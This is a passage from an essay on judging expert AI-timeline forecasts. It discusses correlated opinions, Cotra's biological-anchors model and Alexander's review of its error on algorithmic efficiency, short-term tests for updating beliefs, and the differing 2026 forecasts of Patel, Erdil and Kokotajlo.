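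0.6/0.4 = 1.5

The odds go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. If ten experts all say "a century", and each reached that opinion independently, the reader multiplies by 1.5 ten times. The odds become about 58:1, or 98 percent.

If all ten experts rely on the same reason, for instance that hand-written rules have failed for thirty years, the other nine are certain to agree with the first whether the wait is long or short. Each of the nine multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 60 percent. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how many separate reasons lie behind the ten opinions.

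| Independent reasons behind ten identical answers | Probability of a long wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Schank in 2008 and Silverstein in 2004 gave the same main reason for their forecasts, that the field had hardly come closer to machines that understand natural language in decades. A reader should count that reason once and then look at what else each of them offered.

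Statisticians have a similar rule for averages. If n people each make an error in estimating a date, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With r = 0.2, ten people are worth about 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey would be worth 5.0. Nobody knows the real correlation, but if it is anywhere near this, almost all the benefit of a poll comes from its first few dozen answers.

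A poll is still useful because it averages out individual biases, such as those caused by a bad year in the laboratory, a grant application or a wish to give a reporter an interesting quote. It can also show that experts disagree and that no single date represents the field's view. But it can't correct an error they all share. The speech researchers Moore polled in 2003 thought their standard method of predicting words would last until about 2100, and polling ten times as many people who used that method every day would probably have produced the same answer. Agreement means more when it comes from people with different training, such as a linguist, a neuroscientist and a chip engineer.

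The worst case is when people have adopted the view from each other. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* warns of "deference cascades", in which newcomers adopt a well-known person's opinion and are then counted as additional support for it. The person in question was Yudkowsky, who had himself argued firmly against deferring to Schank. To persuade readers to look at the arguments rather than defer to him, the essay describes his mixed record, using examples that it openly calls cherry-picked.

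### A model built from biology

Looking at the arguments also has dangers, as people found with the most detailed timeline model of the early 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called her method "biological anchors" because she estimated the computing power needed by comparison with living things.

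One anchor was a human childhood. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Another was all of evolution. If 10²⁰ animals were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁵ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, evolution took 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the other anchors lay in between. Cotra weighted them by plausibility and compared the result with forecasts of how quickly computing would become cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She got a 10 percent chance by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and almost an 80 percent chance by 2100.

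Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's method in his December 2021 dialogue. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power there is, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires given that knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. He cited Hans Moravec, who in 1988 correctly forecast the growth of supercomputers but, according to Yudkowsky, wrongly concluded that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was probably too late, because over thirty years researchers would find ways to build AI with less computing power than any she could describe.

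The replies show how hard it can be for an outsider to judge a premise. Commenters disagreed about what Moravec had predicted. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, thought Yudkowsky had misread a passage about when the hardware would exist. Another commenter found "Human equivalence in 40 years" in Moravec's book, which would mean 2028.

A second dispute concerned what drives progress. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that computing power had grown enormously and the number of researchers much less, so it made sense for forecasters to concentrate on computing power. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 just by running on a bigger computer, which it obviously couldn't. Mark Xu suggested that each method benefits from more computing power only up to a point, and that new methods matter mainly because they raise that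 point.

In Christiano's chess figures, whether hardware or algorithms look more important depends on the playing strength chosen as the goal. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, the same computing would have cost less than a thousandth as much, so hardware looks far more important. But if the goal is the playing strength of 2015, algorithms look more important, because the old ones can't reach it at any realistic cost. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

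Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, examined what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast and found that most of her model had held up well. AI had improved mainly through bigger data centers, as she expected, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3.0. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to forecast that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

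A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander puts the gap AI had to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude. With growth by a factor of g per year, crossing it takes 12/log₁₀(g) years, which is 22 years for g = 3.6 and 12 years for g = 10.7. Cotra's own date was later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 extension of her model, it gave 2030.

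Cotra based her assumption mainly on a study of image recognition, in which programs needed 44 times less computing power after seven years, or about 1.7 times less each year. She lowered the rate because researchers can improve faster on one narrow, well-measured task than on something as broad as general intelligence, a plausible argument that moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

She had also told readers that she had done "very little research" on this part and had spent less time on it than on any other. A blogger called Nostalgebraist cited the remark, but mainly to support a different objection. Most readers didn't see how much the forecast depended on this part. In 2022 Alexander himself had changed several of the model's inputs at once and found that the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. One of his changes made algorithms improve faster, but only by about 1.6 times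 a year, roughly half the real figure. Other changes pushed the date later, so the test didn't show how much this one input mattered.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date of 2052 was probably too late, but he emphasized that a new approach would replace the one she had in mind, and in Alexander's judgment none has. The forecast also hasn't been proven wrong yet. Alexander no longer considers 2052 plausible, but the median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel last spring was still 2050 for a similar target.

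Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended using such models more modestly, to limit the range of reasonable dates. Even that requires care, since the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely. Still, Cotra's report had a great advantage over Schank's "not in my grandson's lifetime", because when events went differently, people could find the number that was wrong, replace it and see how the forecast changed.

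### Asking for obstacles and tests

A reader can use what experts know without adopting their dates by asking them what those dates depend on, what stands in the way, and what they expect to see in the next year or two if they are right.

A visitor with no training could have asked Charniak in 1990 what a program would need to follow the conversation about the sprinkler. Charniak would presumably have said that it needed an enormous number of everyday facts, and that people had to write them in. The visitor could then have asked what would happen if a machine could get the facts some other way. Neither would have known the answer, but the visitor would have learned that the long wait depended on the assumption that people had to write in the facts, and would have known to watch for news of a machine that got them another way.

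A short-term test can also provide stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. Suppose people who expect a long wait give a program a 10 percent chance of passing some test within two years, and people who expect a short wait give it 40 percent. Passing would shift the odds toward a short wait by a factor of 4, and failing would shift them toward a long wait by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, the same factor as the expert's opinion in the earlier example.

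Some forecasters already work like this. Epoch AI helped analyze a survey that asked people at the start of 2025 for forecasts about that year. One purpose was to track whether events were heading toward a surge in AI abilities, driven by AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published a well-known scenario of that kind, has admitted that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers' work in early 2025, when it had not yet seen a study by the evaluation group METR that found AI slowing them down. The project later estimated that the speedup did not reach the assumed level until late 2025. Because the project had stated this premise separately, readers could see that it was wrong and shift the scenario by some months instead of rejecting it.

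Others avoid dates altogether. A participant in the discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* described writing a report around a flowchart showing possible paths and how to respond to each event. This suits people who have to make plans, though they still eventually need to know whether to prepare for an event this year or in thirty years.

The approach has weaknesses. Experts can name the wrong obstacle, as the designers of Winograd schemas did when they expected that only a machine with common sense would solve them. Choosing a good test is also difficult, and an expert who wants to be proved right may choose an easy one. Experts who are asked for reasons will also leave out whatever they know but can't express. Asking for a date as well does no harm if people treat it as one more piece of evidence.

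### Two forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel isn't an AI researcher, so few people would accept his forecast on trust. But Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives readers a lot to check. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

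Patel's argument starts from progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the fall of 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models do best where a problem is well defined and the answer can be checked, and Patel thinks AI research fits this description better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, which models have not yet shown much ability to find, whereas AI companies mostly want to know which training method works better.

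He adds evidence from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The analogy needs examining because well-defined tasks may be only a fraction of what AI researchers do, and speeding them up would not necessarily speed up the rest. If these tasks took up half of a researcher's time and AI made them ten times faster, the whole job would take 50 + 5 = 55 percent as long, so the researcher would be less than twice as productive.

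Some readers objected from their own experience. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers one who asked whether Patel had "a real job", since the reader used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. This objection has the same form as the case for trusting Schank. First-hand experience is good evidence about what today's models fail to do in that job, but weaker evidence about the models of 2028. Patel also pointed out that he had argued for a year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn on the job held them back.

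Like Patel, several well-known forecasters revised their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these revisions, along with the views of many skeptics. Most of the revisions followed the same METR report, so they are not independent confirmations. If the report turned out to be wrong, they would all lose some of their support.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same evidence and still expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave much the same account of why they differ. They disagree mainly about whether AI that takes over AI research could keep making rapid progress, through many factors of ten, with a fixed supply of computing power, or would soon run out of improvements. Erdil thinks the evidence for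 rapid progress is too thin and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

Although he is cautious, Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, one of them compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. Transforming an economy may therefore take much longer than developing a clever model.

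Erdil and Kokotajlo are not forecasting when machines will understand language, but unlike Schank and Silverstein, they agree on what divides them and have given probabilities for an event whose outcome we will soon know. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. If it happens, the odds will shift toward Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5. If 2029 begins without it, they will shift toward Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6.
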